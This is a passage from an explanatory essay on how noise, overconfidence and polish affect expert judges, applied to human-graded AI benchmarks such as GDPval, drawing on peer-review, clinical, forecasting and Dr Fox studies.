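Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Submissions to the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more random. But agreement had hardly changed. The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, with a kappa of about 0.34. In both years, most of the agreement was about papers to reject. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

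The committees agreed least about the best work. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This fits the earlier finding that reviewers' scores predicted citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews of the papers they had disagreed about. In 48% of responses, the senior reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements were about how much a paper's contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. So only some disagreements mean that somebody has made a mistake, and that person may not accept this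 even after reading the other side's reasons.

*Noise* divides disagreement into three types. Level noise occurs because some judges are stricter overall than others. Pattern noise occurs because judges react differently to particular cases, and occasion noise occurs because the same judge reacts differently on different days. A preference test removes level noise because a strict judge is strict with both pieces of work.

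Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 review scores to estimate the sources of variation in how reviewers scored papers. Differences in strictness accounted for about 9% of the variation, opinions of a paper that reviewers shared for another 46%, and each reviewer's own opinion of a paper for the remaining 45% or so. If graders of AI work are similar, asking them to compare two deliverables instead of scoring each one removes only a small part of their disagreement.

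### What random error does to a win rate

Random mistakes don't always cancel out. An insurer loses customers when it sets a premium too high and loses money when it sets one too low, so the losses add up. In a preference test, random mistakes cancel out only if the AI and the professional are equally good.

Suppose there are no ties and each judge picks the better piece of work with probability q, whether a human or an AI produced it. If the judges' errors are independent, two judges agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.71 and solving for q shows that, on these assumptions, each expert is right about 82% of the time.

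Now suppose that the AI's work is truly better in a share p of tasks. The AI can win a comparison because its work is better and the judge is right, or because its work is worse and the judge is wrong. Its expected win rate is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If a model's work is truly better than a human's in 10 tasks out of 100, judges who are wrong 18% of the time will miss about two of those 10 wins. They will also wrongly give the model about 16 of the 90 tasks in which the human's work was better, so it ends up with about 24 wins, more than twice as many as it deserves.

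A rearrangement of the formula makes the effect easier to see:

win rate − 50% = (2q − 1) × (p − 50%).

If q is 0.82, 2q − 1 is about 0.65, so random error shrinks the gap between the model's true share and 50% by about a third. The gap shrinks more with weaker judges.

| AI's work truly better in | Win rate if judges are right 90% of the time (82% agreement) | Right 82% of the time (71% agreement) | Right 65% of the time (55% agreement) |
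|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of tasks | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| 10% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| 25% | 30% | 34% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 76% | 62% |
| 100% | 90% | 82% | 65% |

Weak judges make unequal work look equal, so their scores understate the gap between a model and the professionals, whether the model is worse or better. A company could therefore make a mediocre model appear close to human performance by hiring careless graders.

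Reporting how often graders agree makes unreliable grading easier to detect. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its GDPval comparisons. Leaving ties aside, graders who are right 55% of the time could give a model that score even if its work were truly better in only 26% of tasks. But if their errors were random, those graders would agree with each other barely more than half the time. With graders who are right 82% of the time, the same score implies that the model's work was truly better in about 46% of tasks.

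The table also shows that random error can't, on average, lift a model above 50% if its work is worse than the human's in most tasks, though luck can do so in a small test. A model that reliably wins more than half its comparisons is either better in more than half of the tasks or benefits from an error that the judges share.

### When judges make the same mistake

On Science Friday, Kahneman described judgment as a form of measurement in which the instrument is the human mind, and bias as its average error. Random errors favour the AI in one comparison and the human in another, but a shared bias can favour the same side throughout the test. To include this in the formula, let a be the chance that a judge picks the AI's work when it is better, and h the chance that a judge picks the human's work when that is better. The win rate becomes

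pa + (1 − p)(1 − h).

Suppose the AI's work is better in 40% of tasks, and judges recognise this 95% of the time. In the other 60%, the AI's work contains a serious error but reads better than the human's. Judges notice the error 30% of the time, about as often as Schroter's peer reviewers noticed a typical major error. They pick the human's work when they notice it and the AI's when they don't. The AI's win rate is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 80%.

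Two of these judges would agree on 90.5% of the tasks in which the AI was better and 58% of the others. Overall, they would agree on 71% of tasks, the same figure as for GDPval's experts. If judges with the same agreement made only random errors, they would give this model a win rate of about 44%. The organisers could not tell from the agreement figure whether their judges were the kind who give it 44% or 80%.

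Agreement among GDPval's experts can't rule out such a bias, though that doesn't mean they have one. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point with two imaginary committees that accept papers according to how many references they include. The committees would agree, but both would choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence even see an advantage in inconsistent errors, because a consistent error could exclude the same type of paper every time.

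### Ties, hard tasks and matters of taste

The formula leaves out ties, which GDPval's graders can award. GDPval counts it as half an agreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so the 71% isn't just the share of cases in which two experts gave the same verdict. Two graders who called every comparison a tie would agree perfectly without showing which work was better.

A worse model can also score above 50% without any shared bias if the organisers count each tie as a full win. Counting each tie as half a win prevents this, as long as graders call ties equally often whichever side did the better work.

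Some comparisons are also harder than others. Imagine graders who always recognise the better work in 42% of tasks and toss a coin in the rest. They agree on all of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, which is again 71% of all tasks. But each grader is right only 71% of the time, not 82%. If the easy and hard tasks are equally likely to favour the AI, a model that is truly better in 10% of tasks will score 33% with these graders instead of 24%. Leaving ties aside, 82% is closer to an upper limit on the experts' average accuracy than to a best guess.

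GDPval's results suggest that graders' accuracy varies between models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the least capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. If graders were wrong about 18% of comparisons for every model and never called ties, a model whose work was always worse than the professional's would still win 18% of the time. GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Likewise, professionals would win about 18% of comparisons with GPT-5.5 even if its work were always better, but they won only 15.1%. Graders may have made fewer mistakes with these two models, or called ties when they were unsure. They may also have shared a bias in favour of GPT-5.5.

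Differences between judges matter less. If half the judges are always right and half toss coins, random pairs agree 62.5% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 75%, which is the judges' actual average.

The formula also assumes that one piece of work is truly better. That is reasonable when one valuation handles inflation correctly and the other doesn't. But when one report is more thorough and the other is easier to read, two competent graders can weigh those qualities differently without either being wrong. Some of the 29% disagreement in GDPval may be of this kind, which more training or care wouldn't remove.

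### What more judges can fix

Adding judges reduces random error if the organisers combine their verdicts well, for example by majority vote. When judges are each right 82% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 92% of the time and a majority of five 96%. A model that is truly better in 10% of tasks would score 24% with one judge per task, 17% with a majority of three and 13% with a majority of five.

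The organisers have to take the majority verdict on each task before they calculate the win rate. If they count every vote separately, the expected score stays at 24% however many judges they hire. The extra votes make the estimate more precise but no closer, on average, to the true win rate. GDPval's three gradings per attempt narrow the margin of error, but they reduce the pull towards 50% only if OpenAI combines each attempt's verdicts before calculating the win rate.

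Real panels also gain less from extra members than independent judges would. Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper, giving each reviewer the mix of shared and personal opinion they had found in the 2014 scores. In the simulation, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers the first had accepted. The actual figure in 2014 was about 50%. That could have been bad luck in a small sample, but the much larger experiment in 2021 produced almost the same result. The simulation left out discussions between reviewers, and those discussions may have made the reviewers' errors less independent. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

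Adding judges doesn't help on tasks where every judge is guessing, because the majority verdict is still a guess. If judges share a bias, adding more of them makes the score less accurate. In the example where the AI was truly better in 40% of tasks but won 80% of comparisons, majority verdicts from three judges would raise its win rate to 87%, and from five judges to 90%.

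## How confident experts are, and whether confidence tracks accuracy

Judges who share an error can still agree, so organisers might also ask each judge how sure they are. If judges tend to be less sure when they are wrong, a hesitant verdict is a reason to review the work again.

Testing whether judges' confidence tracks their accuracy requires comparisons with known answers. Suppose Anna judges 100 comparisons, says each time that she is 90% sure, and is right 70 times. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ben is also right 70 times but says 70% each time. He is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help organisers find his 30 mistakes because it never varies. Carla says 90% for 50 comparisons and gets 45 right, then says 50% for the other 50 and gets 25 right. She is as accurate and as well calibrated as Ben, but her confidence does help organisers find her mistakes,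 because 25 of the 30 are in the group she rated at 50%.

| Judge | Correct out of 100 | Average confidence | Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 90% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| Ben | 70 | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| Carla | 70 | 70% | 19 points | 0.17 |

The fourth column shows the difference that researchers call resolution. The last column is a score that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Anna scored 0.25, the same as if she had said "50%" every time.

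These measures need many judgments, because even a perfectly calibrated judge who is 90% sure of each of ten comparisons will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

### Clinicians

The best-known experiment on expert confidence is Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). Oskamp's 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students. He gave them the life history of a real man, whom he called Joseph Kidd, in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's personality and behaviour and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20% on average.

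| What the judges had read | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A few facts, such as his age and job | 33% | 26% |
| Plus his childhood | 39% | 23% |
| Plus school and college | 46% | 28% |
| Plus army service and later life | 53% | 28% |

The judges' confidence rose by about 20 points while their accuracy hardly changed. They also revised fewer answers as they went along, changing about 13 of 25 after reading about Kidd's childhood but only about eight after the final instalment. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students.

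Oskamp's experiment shows that judges can feel they understand a case better and better without learning anything that improves their answers. It doesn't show that extra information never helps, because it used only one patient and a very hard set of questions, and people are usually more overconfident about hard questions than easy ones.

Doctors' confidence can also drop far too little when cases are harder. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder cases. The physicians correctly diagnosed 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If graders of AI work behave similarly, their confidence may drop only slightly when errors are harder to spot.

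*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians who made judgments about mental health or personality. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.24. If both follow bell curves, the more confident of two clinicians would be the more accurate about 55% of the time.

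Miller and colleagues interpret this as better than earlier researchers had assumed. They also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. But a correlation doesn't show whether clinicians are overconfident overall, because it would have been the same if every clinician in the 36 studies had added 20 points to their stated confidence.

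Two other findings are relevant to blind tests, in which graders read written reports and make repeated judgments. Clinicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better when they worked from written material, but worst when they made repeated judgments.

Results for physical illness are similar. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviewed 77 studies and found little evidence of good calibration. Some clinicians were overconfident and others were underconfident. Experience didn't reliably improve calibration, although experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising a complex case and lowering their confidence. Goldberg's study of the Bender-Gestalt drawings also found that experienced psychologists were less confident than novices. A grader with 14 years in the job may therefore be more cautious than a beginner, but not necessarily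 about the verdicts that are wrong.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Researchers often test confidence about numbers by asking people for a range. If a person gives 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the true figure. Even a poor forecaster who knows very little can meet this standard by giving wide ranges.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys of American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers. The executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, and also gave a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they had judged those chances correctly, the return would have landed between the two figures about 80% of the time. It did so only 36% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters.

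The researchers had more than 13,300 forecasts, but these covered only about ten years of market returns, including the 2008 crash. The forecasts of all 280 executives who answered in early 2008 missed. A sceptic could reasonably argue that the crash alone explains much of the forecasters' poor record.

The width of the ranges is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the market did next. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, for example from −2% to 12.5%. Historically, the middle 80% of annual returns had covered about 42 points, which anyone could have looked up. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide.

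*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data and followed executives who answered repeatedly. On average, the executives predicted a market return of 5.0%, which matched the average actual return, so they weren't too optimistic about the market. But they were too sure of their forecasts. In the surveys after mid-2011, the actual return fell within the ranges they gave just 24% of the time.

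Executives learned from their mistakes, but very slowly. After a miss, they widened their next range by an average of two points, when it needed to be more than twenty points wider. By their ninth miss, they no longer widened it. Those whose ranges were worst at the start adjusted least.

Forecasting the market is a different task from checking a valuation, so these percentages don't transfer to graders. But Ben-David and colleagues also found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. Overconfidence may be partly a habit people carry from one financial judgment to another.

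### Interviews with random answers

*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether interviewers would notice if an interview contained almost no information. The researchers asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for one semester. The interviewers also received the student's earlier grades, which they knew were the best statistical predictor.

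Some interviewers could ask anything, while others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For some of this second group, the interviewee secretly switched to a random rule after a break halfway through. The interviewee said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. Under this rule, "Do you study every day?" gets a yes and "Do you study every night?" gets a no.

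According to Dana in the NZ Herald, no interviewer reported noticing the random answers. Afterwards, the interviewers rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that the interview had given them valuable information. The average was 3.31 after random answers, 3.00 after truthful yes-or-no answers, and 3.12 after ordinary conversation. These differences weren't statistically significant, so random answers did not detectably reduce how informed the interviewers felt. In a later experiment, participants preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

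The interviews also seemed to make predictions worse. Students' predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with actual grades when they had interviewed the person, and 0.61 when they hadn't met them. Using the earlier grades alone would have given 0.65. This part of the result is less certain, because the researchers used only five interviewees and the estimated harm was close to zero in their second study. The interviewers were also students rather than professionals, and the first half of each "random" interview was truthful.

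Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, ran two studies with people who make hiring decisions. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, the managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better worker. All saw intelligence and conscientiousness test scores, and some also saw scores from an unstructured interview. The managers who saw interview scores were more overconfident and made worse choices. In a third study, students bet points on similar choices, and the more overconfident students won less.

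### Why a coherent story raises confidence

Dana and colleagues give an example of how an interviewer can make sense of almost anything. A woman they knew arrived for a job interview thinking she was five minutes early, but the panel had expected her earlier and thought she was 25 minutes late. They offered her the job, and one interviewer later praised her composure after arriving so late. She was composed because she didn't know she was late. The panel could equally have decided that she was arrogant, and nobody asked a question that would have tested either interpretation.

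The psychiatrist who thought PARRY was being defensive about the underworld did much the same. Once a judge has a story about a person, the judge fits an odd reply into it and feels surer, although the reply may have come from a random rule or a program that failed to parse the question.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a statistical version of this problem in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). People feel most confident when the cues they see agree, but cues agree most often when they repeat the same information. Suppose two cues each have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of a piece of work. If the cues are uncorrelated with each other, they agree in only half of cases, but the best combination of them has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. If the cues have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, they agree in 86% of cases, but the best combination reaches only 0.51,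 hardly better than one cue alone. A judge who treats agreement as strong evidence will feel sure far more often with the second pair, even though it predicts quality less well.

This is a particular problem with fluent AI work. A language model produces each passage to fit the text before it, so its reports are usually internally consistent. In the €263 million valuation, the system might describe the business as stable in the summary, call 6.8% a prudent rate for a stable business in the risk section, and repeat both claims in the conclusion. These passages would agree because the system wrote them to match, so none of them would give a grader an independent check on the rate.

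Human writers can also tell a consistent story about a flawed valuation, but a person who doesn't understand the valuation will often leave contradictions, such as a risk section that conflicts with the forecast. A consistent story, like a tidy table, is therefore better evidence of quality in a person's work than in a machine's. To find the error in the €263 million valuation, a grader has to compare the discount rate with the cash flows, because rereading the story makes it more familiar without revealing the error.

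The experiments on interviews make this effect on graders likely, but they didn't involve AI reports, and not every experiment finds that stories raise confidence. In *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, Niessen, Kausel and Neumann gave people the same kind of information about candidates as either a narrative or numbers. Participants found the narrative more informative and gave it somewhat more weight, but they were no more confident in their predictions and no less accurate. Niessen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Highhouse and others that failed to replicate the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of useful ones. Dana and colleagues had used this effect to explain why interviews made predictions worse. The evidence that people feel informed by worthless material is stronger than the evidence that it damages their judgment.

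### What weather forecasters do differently

Some experts are well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. When such a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Keren (1987) found that expert bridge players were also well calibrated when estimating their chances of making a contract.

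The US National Weather Service began including probabilities of rain in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. A forecaster who issues one every working day learns within hours whether it rained, more than 200 times a year. Forecasters could also learn from their overall record. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, cite a 1967 memorandum on how to improve rain forecasts using a "verification printout", which compared past forecasts with the weather.

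The finance chiefs got clear feedback too, since anybody can look up the S&P 500. But an executive who answered every quarter got only four results a year, each a year after the forecast. Those are probably too few to show somebody that the forecasts they make with 80% confidence are right only 36% of the time, especially if they can blame each miss on an unusual year. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but people rarely get it.

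Graders of deliverables usually get less feedback than either group. A grader who preferred the €263 million valuation would move on to the next task without learning whether that choice was right. Aiyer and colleagues note that clinicians who hear nothing about their decisions may act as if they had heard good news, and graders could easily do the same.

Even good forecasters don't always report what they believe. In Murphy and Winkler's survey of 689 forecasters, about half said their forecasts were influenced by how they thought the public understood probabilities. Some moved their figures closer to 0% or 100%, and others moved them closer to the usual frequency of rain. A grader who wants to seem decisive might similarly report 95% confidence while being only 75% confident.

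### Confidence in judgments of AI work

In the game theory study, where judges guessed whether GPT-5 had written each exam question, those who had seen solutions and felt at least moderately confident were right slightly more often than the judges as a whole. But seeing the solutions, rather than being confident, might account for some or all of the difference. Even if confidence explains all of it, these judges were still wrong nearly half the time.

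In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues asked 89 trainee teachers and 200 experienced ones to tell essays written by ChatGPT from essays written by pupils. Neither group could do so reliably, and both were overconfident, though the experienced teachers showed some signs of judging more accurately.

Both studies concern who wrote the work, but the organisers of a preference test need to know whether graders are right when they feel sure that one deliverable is better. They can check this only on tasks with a criterion. The problem also arises in medicine. In the review by Aiyer and colleagues, 20 of the 77 studies didn't report accuracy, mostly because nobody had established the correct diagnosis.

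Without that check, giving more confident judges more influence is risky. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Asher Koriat had people answer questions with two options and rate their confidence. He then matched them in pairs and adopted the more confident person's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right. But on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident person was more likely to be wrong, because people were more confident in the popular answer whether or not it was correct.

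Whether confidence tracks accuracy could make a large difference in a blind test. Suppose three graders each have a 30% chance of noticing the inflation error and otherwise prefer the €263 million valuation. A majority vote would pick the correct valuation about 22% of the time. If graders who notice the error are always more confident than those who miss it, adopting the most confident grader's verdict would raise that to 66%. But if the wrong report is coherent enough to make the graders who miss the error more confident, the same rule would pick the correct valuation only when all three notice the error, about 3% of the time.

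## Whether polish and fluency sway expert judges

The best-known experiment on whether good delivery can hide a lack of content is a study by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, published in 1973. They introduced an actor to groups of psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured for an hour on game theory in the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. The researchers had coached him to use double talk, invented words, contradictions and references to unrelated topics, all delivered with warmth and jokes. In the half-hour discussion that followed, his answers were just as empty.

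Fifty-five people in three groups heard the lecture and then filled in a questionnaire. Knight reports in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that each group gave more favourable than unfavourable answers, and that nobody recognised the lecture as nonsense.

These listeners were professionals but not game theorists, so the study is mostly evidence about people judging work outside their own field. They also knew Dr Fox's invented credentials, which a blind test would have hidden. There was no genuine lecture for comparison, so nobody knows how much higher a good one would have scored. The eight questions were about satisfaction, and the researchers didn't ask people how much they had learned or test them on it.

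Ware and Williams (1974) tried to fix some of these problems in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*. They had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The three versions made 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with stories and circular discussion filling the gaps. He delivered each version once in a lively, friendly way and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one recording, with no introduction to the lecturer, then rated it and took a 26-question test.

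| | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively delivery: average rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Lively delivery: average test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat delivery: average rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Flat delivery: average test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the lecture with the most content 14 points above the one with the least. When it was lively, the gap was four points and wasn't statistically significant. With about 35 students per group, the true gap could have been as large as ten points, so the students may still have been somewhat sensitive to content. But lively delivery made their ratings a much poorer measure of how much content a lecture had.

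Delivery partly distracted students from the quality of the teaching, but it was also part of that quality. Students scored higher on the test after the lively lectures, because they learned more or at least tried harder. The lively lecture with four points and the flat one with 26 produced the same average test score, and their ratings weren't significantly different either. The students' ratings of those two lectures were therefore about right as a judgment of how well students did afterwards, though poor as a judgment of how much each lecture contained.

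Knight also describes a 1976 follow-up in which the same two researchers varied whether students knew before the lecture that there would be a test. Ratings of the expressive lectures again did not reflect how much the lecturer covered or how much students learned.

*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) showed the original video to several new samples of students. They liked the lecture too, but this time the researchers also asked directly about learning, and the students didn't believe they had learned anything. Psychiatrists likewise noticed how poorly PARRY understood language once Colby asked them to rate its understanding. Judges who give a favourable overall verdict may therefore have noticed a lack of substance but not been asked about it.

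### Layout in GDPval

Unlike Dr Fox's audience, GDPval's graders judge work in their own occupation. An OpenAI experiment gives some idea of how much presentation matters to them.

More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore wrote a long prompt that told it, among other things, to avoid a type of hyphen that some computers display badly, to use common fonts, and to make most charts at least half as wide as the page. They described every formatting error as "a MAJOR ISSUE" and told GPT-5 to turn every page or slide into an image before submitting anything, look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, fix whatever it found, and repeat the checks.

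With this prompt, the black squares disappeared and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. GPT-5 inspected its deliverables as images 97% of the time, up from 15%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points.

The prompt contained no professional knowledge, such as how to choose a discount rate or interpret a contract. But it did have GPT-5 compare its deliverable with the instructions, which could have improved the content a little. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave the model more access to the web and had another copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts, and the five-point gain may include the effect of those changes. Layout probably accounts for much of the gain, but perhaps not all.

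The graders may have been right to care about these flaws. A client can't send investors a report with black squares in it, and a table that runs off the edge of a slide is missing some of its content. The professional who made the competing deliverable would have fixed such problems without being told. If so, GPT-5's work really did get better, and its win rate reflected that.

The less comfortable interpretation is that graders treat layout as a sign of accuracy. A tidy report from a colleague suggests careful calculations, but removing the black squares from GPT-5's pages would not change its calculations. If graders trusted its figures more because the pages looked tidy, some of the gain was undeserved.

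Both can be true, and the balance depends on which comparisons changed. Suppose the prompt turned five losses in every hundred into wins. If GPT-5 had the right figures in all five and had been losing because of its layout, the new verdicts are better than the old ones. If it had the wrong figures in all five, the new verdicts are worse, because the black squares had led graders to reject bad work, though for an irrelevant reason. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how many of the changed comparisons were of each kind.

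Their results by file type leave the same uncertainty. GPT-5 had the highest win rate when the deliverable was plain text, although no model did well on plain text. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate for every other type, including PDFs, slides and spreadsheets. Patwardhan and colleagues see this as evidence of Claude's better visual skills, but they warn that file type may not be the cause, because the occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce slides.

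Slides are supposed to look good, so Claude's advantage there is easy to defend. Its advantage on spreadsheets is harder to explain, because spreadsheets are mainly for calculating and graders mentioned accuracy errors less often for GPT-5 than for Claude. Claude's spreadsheets may have been better organised, and so easier to check and reuse, or the graders may have given too much credit for neatness. The accuracy comparison is uncertain, because graders could mention only the errors they noticed and the researchers assigned each loss a single main reason.

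The same list of reasons is also some evidence that appearance doesn't override everything else for graders. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to provide a promised file or ignored the data they had been given, and graders marked them down for it. Appearance probably matters most when a grader sees no more serious fault, and that will happen more often as models stop making obvious mistakes.

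### Trained writers and general readers

If polish mainly sways people who can't judge the underlying quality, it should sway experts less than other readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this on literary writing, using older models, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading graduate programmes in creative writing, and each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with some examples. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

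In another version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately for each of 30 authors, using everything that author had published.

| Share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

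"Style" means closeness to the famous author, and "quality" means how good the writing was. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results for prompted AI as odds ratios, such as 0.13 for the trained writers on quality. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so its square root gives the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 0.13 therefore corresponds to about a 27% chance of choosing the AI passage. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a later paper on the same experiment, reports a stronger preference among the trained writers, who favoured the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% afterwards.

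The trained writers clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted AI, while the general readers had a modest preference for the AI passages. The general readers barely agreed with each other about individual passages, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. But a small preference shared by many people is enough to push a win rate above 50%, even if each person's judgments are unreliable.

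The judges' reasons help explain the difference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that non-experts mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said one passage was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage's meaning. Prompted AI was poor at the qualities the writers looked for, though good at those that mattered to non-experts.

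Fine-tuning made the experts switch to preferring the AI passages, which they chose 74% of the time for style. Their preference was much weaker for quality, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. Their agreement with each other about quality rose to a kappa of 0.67, while their agreement about style fell slightly.

Results from Pangram, an AI detector, may show part of what fine-tuning changed. Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram scored a passage, the less the trained writers liked it. Clichés and other measurable stylistic features explained about 16% of that relationship. The rest could be due to subtler faults, or to prejudice among writers who recognised AI prose and marked it down. General readers were much less bothered by machine-like prose.

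A passage that loses its clichés and gains a convincing voice is a better passage, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning fooled the experts. Prose is much of what readers want from a novel, whereas a valuation can be elegantly written and still use the wrong discount rate. The excerpts were also short, and 450 words show little about whether a plot works. The human competitors were talented young writers imitating novelists such as Atwood and Rushdie, not the novelists themselves.

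The speed at which the experts' advantage shrank does carry over to other professions. If a finance expert rejects bad AI valuations mainly because they read like AI, fine-tuning the model on good analysts' reports could remove that warning sign without correcting the inflation error. The fine-tuning needn't be expensive. For a typical author, Chakrabarty and colleagues spent $81 on fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel.

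### When anyone can produce the cue

A polished document used to be hard to make, especially for people who weren't good at the job. The economist Michael Spence built a theory of job-market signals on this idea in 1973. A signal can separate good workers from bad ones as long as it is harder for the bad ones to produce. If it becomes effortless for everyone, it no longer carries that information, even if it looks the same.

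The lens model, which splits a judge's accuracy (r) into parts, shows how much damage this can do. The judge in the earlier example had an r of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.45. The first 0.8 was Re, the amount the cues reveal about quality. Suppose AI now adds tidy tables, fluent jargon and sober risk sections to good and bad valuations alike, and Re falls to 0.3. The judge weighs the same cues as consistently as before, but r falls to 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.17. The chance of picking the better of two random valuations drops from 65% to 55%. Even a judge who weighted every cue perfectly and consistently would have an r of only 0.3, which gives about a 60% chance of picking the better valuation.

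That calculation sets C at zero, which assumes that the judge notices nothing beyond the listed cues. If C is 0.17, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, r falls from about 0.51 to 0.27 when polish becomes easy to produce. Unlisted cues then account for more than a third of r, up from about an eighth. A grader who traces the discount rate back to the cash flows was always better than one who skims, and the difference between them grows when polish is easy to produce.

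In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this process using real data from coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a price and a short proposal similar to a cover letter. They had an AI model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal took effort, and proposals that applicants spent longer on tended to score higher. The average score in that period was 5.2.

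Before ChatGPT, employers valued that effort. A proposal that scored about three points higher (one standard deviation) improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a study where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value it, because among applicants who got the job, a score three points higher went with a five-percentage-point higher chance of completing it with a five-star rating.

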